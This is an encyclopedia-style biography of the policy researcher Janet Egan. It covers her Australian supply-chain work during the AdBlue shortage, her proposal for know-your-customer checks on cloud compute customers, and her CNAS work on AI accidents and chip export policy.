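# Janet Egan's career: from Australian national security policy to the Center for a New American Security

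## Work in the Australian government

Janet Egan is an Australian policy researcher working on artificial intelligence (AI) and national security at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. She began her career in the Australian public service, became a director in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, and later moved into research on how governments can use computing power to govern AI. She has argued that firms renting out large amounts of computing power should check who their customers are. She has also written on US policy towards AI chips and urged Australia to host data centres where companies train AI models.

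Egan holds a BA in political philosophy from Monash University and a Master in Public Policy from the Harvard Kennedy School, according to her official CNAS biography, *Janet Egan*. Just Security's biography, also titled *Janet Egan*, adds her later title of deputy director of the CNAS Technology and National Security Program. Neither biography gives years for her degrees or government posts, so the firm dates in her early career come from the history of the one office whose work she has described publicly.

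### The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) advises the prime minister and the Cabinet, the senior ministers who make the government's main decisions. According to PM&C's *National security*, it develops national security policy and coordinates other agencies' work on subjects including counterterrorism, intelligence, cyber security and critical infrastructure. An official there spends much of the day getting departments with different interests to agree.

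According to CNAS, Egan worked on 5G security, cyber security, countering foreign interference, foreign investment and trade, and the regulation of critical infrastructure. Most of these involve both commerce and security. When a foreign company bids for a port or an electricity network, for instance, one department sees an investment and another a possible security risk.

The best-known Australian case is 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks. In August 2018 the government told telecommunications carriers that they could not adequately protect their networks if they used suppliers likely to take extrajudicial directions from a foreign government. This guidance effectively excluded the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE. Egan's biographies do not connect her with the decision, but they list her as a member of the prime minister's taskforce on critical technologies, the government's term for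 technologies, including AI, that could greatly help or harm the national interest. The public record does not show what she did on the taskforce.

### The Office of Supply Chain Resilience

Her best-documented post is as the first director of policy in the Office of Supply Chain Resilience (OSCR), which the government set up in mid-2021. The 2021–22 federal budget gave A$98.8 million over four years to supply chain resilience and "public sector capability" together, so OSCR's share was smaller. Health Dispatch's *Budget confirms the creation of new bureaucracy for supply chain* reported that the new body would span three departments and be based mainly in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

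Egan says OSCR was already taking shape before the pandemic's shocks. She was correcting the podcaster Joseph Walker (2026), who had introduced the office in *The Geostrategic Case for Compute in Australia* as a response to the disruptions of COVID-19. She said the 5G debate had shown officials that a security decision could have large economic effects, and ministers increasingly wanted to know where Australia relied on foreign countries for essential goods. OSCR was meant to bring the economic and security views of supply chains together in one part of government. The two accounts are compatible if the idea came before the pandemic and the money came after it began. The budget came more than a year into the pandemic, and its stated purposes included the COVID-19 response.

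### The AdBlue shortage

A few months after OSCR opened, Australia nearly ran out of AdBlue, the common trade name for diesel exhaust fluid, which is about one third urea and two thirds purified water. Modern diesel engines inject it into the exhaust to cut emissions of nitrogen oxides. Egan recalls that her office first had to find out what the fluid was, and then whether trucks could run without it. They could not, or at least not safely, because switching the system off can damage the engine, and the Heavy Vehicle National Law prohibits reprogramming an engine to avoid using the fluid. Miranda Lello (2023), an energy department official, later explained this to the competition regulator in *Brenntag Australia's application for revocation of authorisation AA1000598*. Her department roughly estimated that even a short gap in supply could cost the economy more than A$100 million a day.

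The AdBlue shortage began when Chinese urea makers started restricting exports in July 2021, and international prices rose by half between September and October, according to The Conversation's *Australia's shortage of diesel additive AdBlue is serious*. Egan says that officials found no evidence of deliberate economic coercion, and suggests that China may have wanted to limit a polluting industry before the Beijing Winter Olympics. The Australian Trucking Association, in *Government must act urgently to protect AdBlue supply* (2021), instead attributed the near-halt in exports to an attempt to cool Chinese fertiliser prices. That explanation also points away from coercion, so her main claim holds up better than the motive she suggests.

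OSCR had built models to detect this sort of dependence. They used Comtrade, the United Nations database of trade statistics, to find critical goods that came from only a few places. The data included urea but did not separate the low-grade urea that farmers spread on crops from the high-grade (or "technical grade") urea that goes into AdBlue. Fertiliser urea does not meet the standard for AdBlue, so a country can have plenty of it and still have almost no technical-grade urea.

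The Australian Border Force's *Classification of Technical Grade Urea and Diesel Exhaust Fluid* (2023) supports her account. It confirms that Australia introduced separate import codes for the two products only on 1 April 2022, after the crisis. Better codes would have been of limited help, though, because Lello's department receives official trade data two months in arrears, and she puts the industry's stock of refined urea before the disruption at about three weeks. On those figures, stocks would have run out before the shortfall appeared in the statistics. OSCR learned of the problem from companies, which rang to say that their suppliers could no longer get stock.

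Egan recalls that 80 to 90% of trucks relied on AdBlue, but Walker put the share of the road transport fleet at about half, as does The Strategist's *Supply-chain vulnerabilities again highlighted by AdBlue shortage*. Half the fleet was enough to threaten food deliveries. Nothing in the government documents on the shortage supports Egan's higher figure. She may have confused it with the share of the Australian AdBlue market that depended on imported technical grade urea, which was about 90% according to the *Statement regarding AdBlue supply* (2021) from Incitec Pivot, the fertiliser company that made the other 10%.

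#### What the government tried

On 9 December 2021 the government announced an AdBlue Taskforce of business leaders and the chief scientist. In the announcement, *AdBlue supplies in Australia*, the Department of Industry put stocks at more than 15 million litres, close to five weeks of normal demand, and urged people not to buy extra. At the 4 million litres a week that the industry minister, Angus Taylor, cited the following month, 15 million litres would last a little under four weeks. The day before the announcement, the Australian Trucking Association had complained that officials were telling it not to panic without giving it any figures.

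Egan describes the following weeks as messy, with little sleep. She called operators of the world's largest charter aircraft to ask how much fluid they could carry and what it would cost, although two thirds of the cargo would have been water. She asked the military where its biggest ships were and whether they could collect supplies. Officials discussed rationing with the states, Australian diplomats looked for spare stock in the northern hemisphere, and ministers secured urea from Indonesia. The Department of Industry's *Increasing AdBlue supplies and protecting Australia's transport industry* puts the amount at 5,000 tonnes, enough for about another month of AdBlue.

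Egan says that Australia had enough for a while, and that frightened buyers then hoarded and created the shortages they feared. Lello agrees that panic buying was a key contributor. The truckers' association partly blamed the government, telling the competition regulator that poor information in the first weeks had led operators to buy whatever they could.

The largest source of relief was Incitec Pivot's fertiliser plant at Gibson Island in Brisbane. Egan says the plant was closing, the government got the closure delayed, and the plant then combined lower-grade urea with a reagent shipped from Germany to make high-grade urea. Her account is broadly right, but two parts of it differ from the documents.

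The evidence suggests that the government paid to change what the Gibson Island factory made, rather than to delay its closure. Incitec Pivot had announced in November 2021, in *Gibson Island manufacturing operations to cease at end of 2022*, that it could not find affordable gas and would stop manufacturing at the end of December 2022. The plant therefore had a year left when the crisis struck. It stopped making urea in January 2023, according to Grain Central (2024), so the planned date moved by weeks at most. A radio presenter suggested to Taylor that the company had kept going only because the Commonwealth asked. In the Department of Industry's *Interview with Hugh Hogan, ABC Country Hour*, Taylor said that the plant was profitable to run and that the federal money, just over A$29 million, paid for the switch to high-grade urea.

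The German reagent also came later than her account suggests. By 25 January 2022, the plant was producing more than 3 million litres of AdBlue a week, around 75% of national need, up from about a tenth of the market in December. The trial with the German additive had not yet begun when the government announced this in the Department of Industry's *Ramp up in local AdBlue production keeps Australia moving*. Incitec Pivot already knew how to make AdBlue directly from molten urea at the plant, and the early increase must have come from making much more of it that way.

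Egan's claim that the government solved the problem "within months" is accurate. According to the *Determination* (2022) by the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the competition regulator, supply had stabilised by early February 2022, when officials disbanded the crisis coordination group. That was about two months after the taskforce began. It is hard to judge how much of the credit belongs to OSCR, because the ministerial announcements name the taskforce, the industry department and the coordination group, and Egan herself describes an effort in which every agency had a small stake.

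In December 2022, after the emergency had ended, Australia still bought 71% of its urea from China, according to Lello's figures. Once Gibson Island closed, it had no domestic source of technical grade urea. The government responded with a reserve of 7,500 tonnes, about five weeks of demand, and grants for new local production.

OSCR has since moved to the industry department, and its methods now look like a response to that summer. The Department of Industry's *Office of Supply Chain Resilience* describes a framework in which officials combine trade data with information from businesses and assess whether industry can handle a disruption by itself before choosing a remedy. Fuel additives are among the goods OSCR monitors. Egan says the work has become far more professional since her "scrappy days" on the phones.

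### Why government is fast or slow

Egan learned from AdBlue that a government can move very quickly when the prime minister and ministers treat something as a national priority. Walker suggested that governments have a glacial mode and a crisis mode, and wished for something in between. The closest Egan had seen was a small unit of determined people with authority from above. She gave the example of a 2019 deregulation taskforce, which looked at rules from a small business's point of view and asked, among other things, why a builder licensed in one state had to go through the whole licensing process again to work in another.

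Egan thinks the usual slowness comes from public servants learning over time to follow process more than to think about outcomes, not from a lack of talent. The hierarchy also protects individual leaders from risk, which gives them a reason to keep to their own areas and avoid annoying anyone. In her view, overcoming this takes people who care about the result and are willing to upset others, as well as support from their superiors.

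This reading of the AdBlue episode is plausible but partial. Ministers had an advantage that most national projects lack, because a factory that could make the product already existed. Competing companies may not normally share stock levels or divide up deliveries, but the ACCC gave AdBlue suppliers interim permission to do so on 22 December 2021, one day after they applied. Lello estimates that without such permission officials would have had to deal with each company separately, stretching the response from days to weeks. Some of what Egan calls process was therefore there to protect customers from cartels, and the response was fast because the regulator could lift the rule quickly, under conditions and for a limited time. This matters for her later work, because she cites the AdBlue episode when she argues that Australia could build data centres fast.

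### Compute, training and export controls

At CNAS Egan turned from urea to another concentrated supply chain, that of *compute*, the computing power and infrastructure that developers use to build and run AI models. In CNAS's *AI and Policy, Both Foreign and Domestic* (2026) the term covers specialised chips, data centres and the energy that powers them. Compute appeals to people who want to govern AI because it is physical. A large data centre stays where it is and others can usually find it, whereas anyone can email a dataset or an algorithm across a border.

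Developers use compute in two main ways. *Training* creates a model by processing enormous amounts of data and adjusting the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, until it performs well. *Inference* is running the finished model for users. Egan stresses that companies prefer to keep a training run in one or two huge clusters, or a handful at most, because the chips must work closely together, while they can spread inference over many sites, large and small. She cites outside researchers' estimates that training and research account for a third to a half of the leading companies' spending on compute.

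The usual measure of training compute is the *FLOP*, or floating-point operation: one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on a decimal number. A common rule of thumb for language models is

total FLOP ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens in the training data),

where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is a total, like the distance a car has travelled. The speed of a chip is a separate quantity, in FLOP per second.

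*Export controls* are rules that ban the sale of sensitive goods to certain countries or buyers, or require a licence for it. On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department extended them to the most advanced AI chips bound for China and to much of the equipment China would need to make its own. The first version of the rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and how fast they exchange data with other chips, because training a large model depends on both. The US government has revised the controls several times since.

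## Harvard and the proposal for identity checks on compute customers

The October 2022 export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, but they could still rent the same chips over the internet. Egan moved into AI governance with a proposal to address this gap. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) argued that the US government should make compute providers check who their biggest customers are. A *compute provider* is a firm that gives others access to computing power, most often a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services. A *know-your-customer (KYC) scheme*, a model taken from banking, requires a business to verify who its customers are and report those that pose a high risk.

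Egan wrote the paper while she was at the Harvard Kennedy School. Her co-author, Lennart Heim, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that split off from Oxford University in 2021. GovAI published the paper and listed it in its *Annual Report 2023*. Egan does not appear to have held a post there. The paper gives her affiliation as the Harvard Kennedy School, and she is not on GovAI's staff list of May 2024 or its *Team* page in November 2026. The 2024 list leaves out people on GovAI's three-month fellowships, so she could have been there briefly, but her CNAS biography does not mention it.

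In December 2023, Egan and Heim sent the US Commerce Department comments titled *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023). The author's note, the best record of her position at the time, describes Egan as a master's student, a research assistant at Harvard's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, and a director in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet on unpaid leave. She was therefore still formally an Australian official when she began advising the US government, though she and Heim wrote in a personal capacity.

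### Why monitor rented chips instead of banning them

Some members of Congress wanted to close the gap with a ban. A July 2023 bill would have stopped US firms from supporting remote use of controlled chips by anyone in China or Macau. Egan and Heim opposed this because they expected US cloud companies to lose business and Chinese developers to turn to their own chips or to providers in other countries, where the US government would know little about what they were doing.

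Their main argument rests on the difference between selling a chip and renting it out. Once a chip is sold, the seller can't stop the buyer from reselling it, using it for military research, or joining it with thousands of others in a cluster that can train a powerful model. A cloud customer gets only computing time. The provider already knows how much time each customer uses, because it bills by the chip-hour, and it can end the service at any time. A government can therefore aim its rules at particular users and the largest projects, and tighten them quickly if the risks grow.

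Cutting off a customer stops a training run that is under way, but a finished model is a set of files that the customer can copy and keep. Monitoring therefore prevents harm only if someone notices a dangerous project before it ends. The authors do not discuss this limit.

### How the scheme would work

The checks would apply only to customers whose total FLOP exceeded a threshold. Egan and Heim wanted to cover *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because these take the most compute to train. They suggested an initial threshold near the amount of compute OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, its leading model in 2023. That threshold would have covered only a handful of models. Two months later, in their comments to the Commerce Department, they backed a higher threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which President Biden had just adopted in an executive order. No existing model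 had reached it, so the checks would begin with the next generation of models.

A provider can estimate a customer's total from its own records:

total FLOP = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed in use × time.

Egan and Heim proposed warnings at 50% and 80% of a computing threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without having passed the checks would lose access. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and uses 40% of that capacity, or 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second in total. With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, the warnings would come after about 145 and 231 days, and the customer would reach the threshold after about 289.

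A larger cluster leaves less time to react. Heim and Egan calculate that finishing a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 60 days would take at least 48,000 H100s, then among Nvidia's best chips, and cost at least $350 million. The 80% warning would come on day 48, with 12 days left. They argue that in practice providers would know much sooner, because customers have to negotiate orders of this size in advance. They expect most customers either to stay far below the threshold or to plan from the start to exceed it, so the warnings are mainly a backstop.

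The provider would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors and board members, and details of the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company. The US financial rule that the authors borrow counts anyone who owns at least 25% of a company or exercises substantial control over it. The provider would check these details against government registries, ask in broad terms what the compute was for, and watch for changes in how the customer used it.

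It would also have to report any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile defined by the government. One possible sign is being on the *Entity List*, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled US technology. Others are unclear funding, a request for far more compute than leading models need, and close ties between a company's board and a country of concern. Some of these signs are so broad that a start-up with a director who also holds a post at a Chinese research institute could match the profile. A report would not bar the customer, however. Egan and Heim wanted to require licences only for organisations on the Entity List, while the government learned more about what other Chinese customers were doing.

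A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme and could order providers to pause or stop serving customers who broke the rules. The State Department would press other countries to adopt similar rules, starting with those that have many data centres. Eventually, an intergovernmental body would set common standards, as the Financial Action Task Force does for money laundering. Egan and Heim preferred persuasion, but noted that the United States could threaten to withhold chips from countries or companies that refused.

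### The evidence from banking

The history of KYC in banking partly supports the proposal but also shows how it could fail. Between 1972 and 1985, regulators did not enforce the reporting rules in the US Bank Secrecy Act, and compliance was low. Compliance rose sharply in 1985 after they fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Egan and Heim concluded that regulators must be willing to impose serious penalties from the start. They also suggested paying rewards to employees who report violations.

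Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers split large sums into smaller ones and spread them over several days or accounts. This practice, called *structuring*, later became a crime in its own right.

Compliance is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, and that institutions worldwide spent $274.1 billion. They expect a compute scheme to cost far less, because banks must check every customer, while only a few AI developers can afford to cross the threshold. This reasoning is sound as long as the threshold stays high. Egan and Heim show that penalties produce reports, but they don't estimate how much crime the banking rules prevent, so it is unclear how useful the reports are.

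### Objections and replies

A developer could do the equivalent of structuring in the cloud by dividing its work among several providers and staying under the threshold at each. Egan and Heim proposed that providers look for single customers posing as several and share information with one another. Sharing customer data among competitors can break antitrust law, so they asked the government to publish guidance on what it would allow, as US agencies had done for cyber threats in 2014. They also suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two firms find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

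Splitting a training run across clusters would slow it down, which probably protects the scheme better than either measure. In their comments to the Commerce Department, Heim and Egan also proposed that providers report every six months how much compute they had rented to each region, including rentals below the threshold. A sudden rise in small orders from China might then reveal that customers were splitting orders to stay below it.

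A customer could also hide behind a shell company. Egan and Heim's reply relied partly on a US rule, due to start in January 2024, that required companies to tell the Treasury who owned them. Providers could then ask customers for information they already had. This reply has been weaker since March 2025, when the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Egan and Heim also suggested that officials themselves investigate some customers, which remains practical while there are few of them to investigate.

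Heim and Egan respond to privacy concerns by saying that a provider needs only the information it already uses for billing and setting up the order, and does not need to see a customer's code or data. This leaves the provider uncertain about what the customer is doing, since running a popular model can take as much compute as training one. They describe some signs that a provider could observe from outside. Training keeps most data traffic inside one cluster, while a model in use sends a steady stream of answers to many internet addresses, with traffic usually falling at night. They present this as early research.

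The proposal raises concerns about conflicts of interest as well as privacy from the government. Semafor's *White House could force cloud companies to disclose AI customers* pointed out in September 2023 that cloud companies often have a stake in their customers' rivals. Microsoft, for example, was a major investor in OpenAI, and it would have to report the plans of a start-up that rented its chips to build a competitor to ChatGPT.

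The proposal does not yet have a good way to cover developers that own their data centres, such as Google and Meta, because they can use their chips without going through an outside provider. Egan and Heim suggested that such companies could monitor their own use and keep the same records, though this would leave some of the companies with the most compute reporting on themselves. They called for more research on the question and thought the president would probably have to grant new legal authority.

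#### Can a fixed threshold last?

Better algorithms let developers get the same results from less compute, so a threshold that captures dangerous models one year may miss them the next. Semafor's reporter thought the government's figure could be out of date before officials settled on it. Egan and Heim foresaw the problem and proposed that government and industry review the threshold regularly, lowering it if training became more efficient and possibly raising it if society became better at handling the risks.

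Egan and Heim expected the compute used to train leading models to keep doubling every six to 12 months, so a fixed threshold would cover more developers each year. More efficient training would also let other developers match older leading models without crossing the threshold.

Regulators could then keep the threshold high and see who was building the most advanced models, but they would miss weaker models that might still be dangerous. Repeatedly lowering it would draw in many more customers and remove the main reason to expect low costs. Egan and Heim accepted the first limitation. They acknowledged that some small models already raised concerns about biological and chemical weapons, and left those to other safeguards. With a high threshold, the scheme can give early notice of new capabilities at the frontier, but it cannot contain a capability once it takes little compute to develop.

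### Four roles for compute providers

In March 2024 Egan and seven co-authors, Heim among them, put identity checks into a wider plan. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, compare compute providers to airlines, which have to keep security plans and passenger records, check identities and sometimes refuse boarding. They give compute providers four roles:

- securing AI models and customers' data against theft, and data centres against attack;
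- keeping records of who uses how much compute, which also help investigators after an incident;
- verifying who customers are and some basic facts about their work, such as whether a training run is large enough to require a report to the government;
- enforcing the rules by limiting or refusing compute to customers who break them.

The authors think that providers could do much of this with data they already hold. But they note that without access to a customer's code and data, a provider cannot currently tell what data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. A provider can find out who is training a very large model, but not whether the model is dangerous. This limit applies equally to the 2023 proposal.

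This paper again lists Egan's affiliation as the Harvard Kennedy School. The authors note that none of them necessarily agrees with every claim in it, so the paper is weaker evidence of her views than the two documents she wrote with Heim alone.

### US policy on cloud customers

The US government was considering identity checks on cloud customers before Egan wrote about them. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create know-your-customer (KYC) requirements for US cloud providers, as Tech Policy Press' *Cloud Wars* recounts. The order addressed hacking and followed the SolarWinds breach, in which operators linked to Russia entered US government networks partly through Microsoft's cloud services. Industry resistance then stalled the rules, according to Allison and Triolo's *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (2024).

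By 2023 several organisations were calling for KYC checks aimed at AI. Microsoft had proposed them, and GovAI's *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, which Heim co-wrote, recommended them for very large purchases of compute. A month before Egan and Heim's paper, Semafor reported that the White House was considering such a rule, and named OpenAI, Microsoft and the RAND Corporation, a think tank, as supporters.

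Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development of AI, on 30 October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report any foreign customer who trained a model that could aid malicious cyber activity. The initial threshold was 10²⁶ FLOP. The order came out the same month as Egan and Heim's paper, but no source shows that the paper influenced it. GovAI claims only that the US government was exploring measures of this kind. Heim and Egan welcomed the order and asked the department to cover models with dangerous uses beyond hacking. The 2024 paper also argued for extending the checks to domestic customers.

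The Commerce Department published its proposed rule in January 2024. Cloud companies would have to verify the identity of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, and make sure resellers of their services did the same. For each large training run by a foreign customer, they would have to report the expected amount of compute, the start and end dates, and the customer's cybersecurity practices and past breaches. The government could make companies close accounts it considered a threat.

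Kevin Allison and Paul Triolo, two consultants on technology and geopolitics, accepted that some form of KYC was coming but doubted that this version would work well. Cloud companies do not normally know how a customer tests its models or whether hackers have broken into its systems, so they would have to rely on what the customer told them. Officials might still be unable to judge the risk from the answers. The rule also rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1970s law that underpins US sanctions, and legal scholars had warned that presidents who overused it might provoke a court challenge.

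Allison and Triolo were more concerned about how US allies would react. Allies might not want an American agency to collect details of their companies' AI projects and be able to cut off those companies' access to compute. French AI experts had already told President Macron that the plan could "reinforce American dominance". Allison and Triolo preferred a system in which developers report to their own governments, which then share selected information. Cloud companies would only confirm that a developer had reported.

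Much of this criticism does not apply to Egan and Heim's version, which relied on billing data and asked customers for less information. They too had warned that customers might leave US providers if Washington acted alone. The two pairs disagree mainly about timing. Egan and Heim thought the US share of the cloud market was large enough for a domestic scheme to work at first, but that diplomacy would be needed to secure it in the longer term. Allison and Triolo pointed to the chip controls, where the United States acted first and then struggled to persuade the Netherlands and Japan to follow.

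Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His own 2021 order on cloud customers remained, but the Commerce Department's proposal did not become a binding rule. The repeal also removed one of the reasons Egan and Heim had given against a ban. They had argued that the government had time to wait, partly because the order made US developers report their safety test results, so officials would learn the dangers of each new generation of models before Chinese developers reached it.

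In spring 2026, cloud providers still had no binding duty to verify their customers, according to "Closing the Remote Access Loop", a letter in *Issues in Science and Technology* by a visiting fellow in the CNAS programme that Egan helps to lead. The letter cites Shenzhen University, which used banned Nvidia chips through Amazon Web Services. Reuters journalists discovered this in Chinese procurement documents. The case is good evidence that the gap existed and that nobody was monitoring it. It is weaker evidence for a high compute threshold, since a university is unlikely to have spent close to the $350 million that a 10²⁶ FLOP run would have cost. Egan and Heim's 2023 paper allowed for a second tier of light identity checks on all cloud customers, which would have had a better chance of detecting the university's use of the chips.

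Congress has meanwhile returned to export controls with the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls on chips to remote use through the cloud. By spring 2026 the House of Representatives had passed the bill and the Senate was considering it. Cloud companies would need to identify their customers to comply, which is why the letter's author wants a KYC scheme alongside the bill. Whether the result resembled Egan's proposal would depend on how the Commerce Department used its new power. Requiring licences for organisations on the Entity List would match what she and Heim recommended, while a rule against all Chinese customers would be the ban they opposed.

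## Work at the Center for a New American Security

Egan moved from Harvard to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) between March 2024, when she still gave Harvard as her affiliation, and early 2025. Her CNAS biography doesn't give a starting date. She was already a senior fellow when TIME published Egan, Scharre and Chilukuri's *As Trump Reshapes AI Policy, Here’s How He Could Protect America’s AI Advantage*, soon after President Trump returned to office. On 19 August 2025, CNAS's *Export Controls* (2025) still listed only that title for her. By November she was also deputy director of the Technology and National Security Program, according to her biography in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025).

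CNAS still described Egan as senior fellow and deputy director on 26 August 2026. In a December 2026 copy of CNAS's *Sovereign Agents* page, the staff menu does not list her among the resident experts. The public record does not show whether her post has changed.

The programme studies AI, biotechnology and quantum technology, and its AI work includes a multiyear project called the AI Security and Stability Initiative. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of the research on risks from advanced AI, supported Egan's July 2025 report on chip exports. Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs give away part of their wealth, supported her November report on AI accidents. CNAS says that it keeps editorial control and takes no institutional positions, so the arguments are the authors' own.

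### AI accidents and public trust

Egan argues that a serious AI accident would hurt the American AI industry as well as the immediate victims. In "The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment", which Just Security published in March 2025, she compares AI with nuclear power. In the early 1970s, more than half of Americans supported building more nuclear plants. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, and by 1984 nearly two thirds opposed it. She cites a statistical analysis that associates the accident with a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide. She thinks a comparable AI disaster, such as an attack with a biological weapon that AI helped to design, could lead to harsh regulation and let China overtake the United States.

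Three Mile Island killed nobody, as Egan and colleagues point out, so a public backlash can be far larger than the damage. But the comparison probably overstates how much accidents contributed to the decline of US nuclear power. Utilities had been cancelling reactor orders since the mid-1970s, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected.

Aviation is the report's more hopeful example. Early airline leaders wanted federal safety rules because they expected the rules to win passengers' trust, and flying became much safer and more popular after Congress created a single aviation regulator in 1958. Egan and colleagues admit that the analogy is loose, because aircraft fail in obvious ways while the risks of AI are more varied and speculative.

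In March Egan's immediate concern was the AI Safety Institute, the government's main centre for testing advanced models. The administration reportedly planned to dismiss 500 people at the institute's parent agency. She wanted to keep the staff's expertise, create a central system for reporting AI incidents, and agree in advance on what companies and officials would do in a crisis. The institute continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

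The November report turned these ideas into a longer programme. Egan and colleagues want the government to notice new dangers early, change its rules quickly and contain incidents when they happen. Their recommendations include:

- making CAISI the lead agency on AI risks and giving it enough money for the job;
- protecting employees of AI companies who report dangers;
- writing contingency plans, rehearsing them with companies and reviewing every major incident afterwards;
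- drafting a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing, in case voluntary arrangements fail.

They have good evidence that the government should not rely on companies' promises. Google agreed in 2024 to report publicly on what its systems could do, but released Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before publishing even a brief account of the model. AI models can also gain capabilities sooner than specialists expect. Most virologists in one survey expected no AI model to outperform a top virology team on a test of laboratory problem-solving until after 2030. By 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had matched such a team and outscored 94% of individual experts.

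This evidence supports a stronger conclusion than Egan and colleagues draw. They expect voluntary information sharing to become inadequate as it costs companies more, yet they would only prepare a mandate and hold it in reserve. The AdBlue shortage suggests that waiting is risky. Australia's competition regulator could let suppliers cooperate within a day because it already had the legal power to do so. A mandate that still needs an act of Congress would take much longer to use.

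They are cautious because they think badly designed rules could make the United States lose its lead. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, which Egan and seven CNAS colleagues had advised on in a joint submission, also promised to remove "onerous regulation". Egan and colleagues point to the European Union, whose share of notable AI models fell from almost a fifth in 2021 to 5.2% in 2024. But the EU's AI Act came into force only in August 2024, so it cannot explain most of that fall. They also oppose a patchwork of state laws, but warn that blocking those laws without a federal replacement would leave gaps in national security.

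### Chip exports: "protect and promote"

Egan has written most about who should be able to buy American AI chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the Framework for AI Diffusion, which extended export controls from a few adversaries to most of the world. Close allies could buy chips almost without limit, China and Russia could buy none, and a large middle group could buy limited quantities, though companies that met security standards could buy more.

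Egan and Spencer Michaels, a researcher working with the programme, endorsed the Framework's security aims in CNAS's *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025). They asked the Trump administration to keep compute at the centre of its policy, stop smuggling to China, and prevent adversaries from training frontier models through the cloud. They wanted to keep something like a cap on countries that could overtake the United States, naming the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, while letting small orders through easily. They also added a new, fifth objective, that the government should promote American AI abroad, because the Framework's complexity and broad controls had alarmed US partners.

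Two weeks later the administration rescinded the Framework and announced AI partnerships with the same two Gulf countries. In July, Egan's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) set out a "protect and promote" strategy for the new situation. The United States and its closest allies would keep the largest computing clusters, where companies train frontier models. American companies would sell everyone else "subfrontier" compute, enough to run AI services but not to lead the field.

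The strategy depends on how quickly AI becomes cheaper to develop. Egan cites research showing that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves about every eight months:

compute needed after *t* months = compute needed today × 2^(−*t*/8).

A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would therefore take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP in two years. No country can keep a particular capability to itself for long, but the one with the most compute can keep reaching new capabilities first. It can also run more copies of its models and more experiments, which help it build the next generation.

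Egan's case for promotion rests largely on the example of Huawei. The company sold 5G equipment around the world before the United States and its allies understood the security risk. Removing the equipment has been expensive. Congress authorised another $3 billion for rural American networks in late 2024, and the British company BT put its own costs at about $646 million. Egan fears that countries which build their AI on Chinese data centres will be vulnerable to espionage, censorship and pressure from Beijing. She gives the example of Norway, whose share of China's salmon imports fell from about 90% to less than 30% after the Nobel committee honoured a Chinese dissident in 2010.

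The Huawei case shows that infrastructure is hard to replace, but that governments will replace it if they are worried enough. Dependence on American technology carries similar risks for the buyer. Egan cites Washington's use of the SWIFT banking network against Iran as a model of the influence AI could bring, and that example gives partners reason to want their own compute. She proposes to reassure them with *confidential computing*, which keeps data encrypted even while a chip processes it, so the American provider cannot read it. This would protect a customer's secrets, but it would not stop Washington from cutting off the supply of chips.

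### The data centres in the United Arab Emirates

The UAE agreement tests whether the distinction between frontier and subfrontier compute can be maintained. According to Egan, it includes a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and reportedly lets the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year through 2027. A fifth would go to G42, the country's leading AI company, and the rest to American companies building there. For each facility G42 builds in the UAE, it must also build an equivalent one in the United States.

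Egan supports the partnership on the condition that it includes strong physical and cyber security, identity checks on cloud customers, and measures to stop anyone from diverting chips to China. The UAE has cheap energy and a government that can approve projects quickly, while some data centres in Virginia wait four to seven years to connect to the grid. If the United States refused to take part, it would lose influence over a wealthy country that also has close ties to China. For now the UAE has no other source of comparable chips, so Washington can insist on safeguards.

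The quantities are hard to describe as subfrontier. A year's imports would be two and a half times the 200,000 chips in the cluster that xAI used to train Grok 4, the most compute-intensive model at the time of Egan's report. G42's share alone, 100,000 chips a year, is about double the number she and Heim had calculated was needed to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 60 days. The campus would have as much power as a leading training run is expected to need by 2030, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank Egan cites.

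American ownership of most of the chips reduces the risk, but Egan's recommendations for the Gulf include no numerical limit to replace the cap she supported in April. She also gives a reason to doubt promises about China. G42 agreed to give up its Chinese investments as part of an earlier deal with Microsoft, and reportedly transferred them to another fund controlled by its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed.

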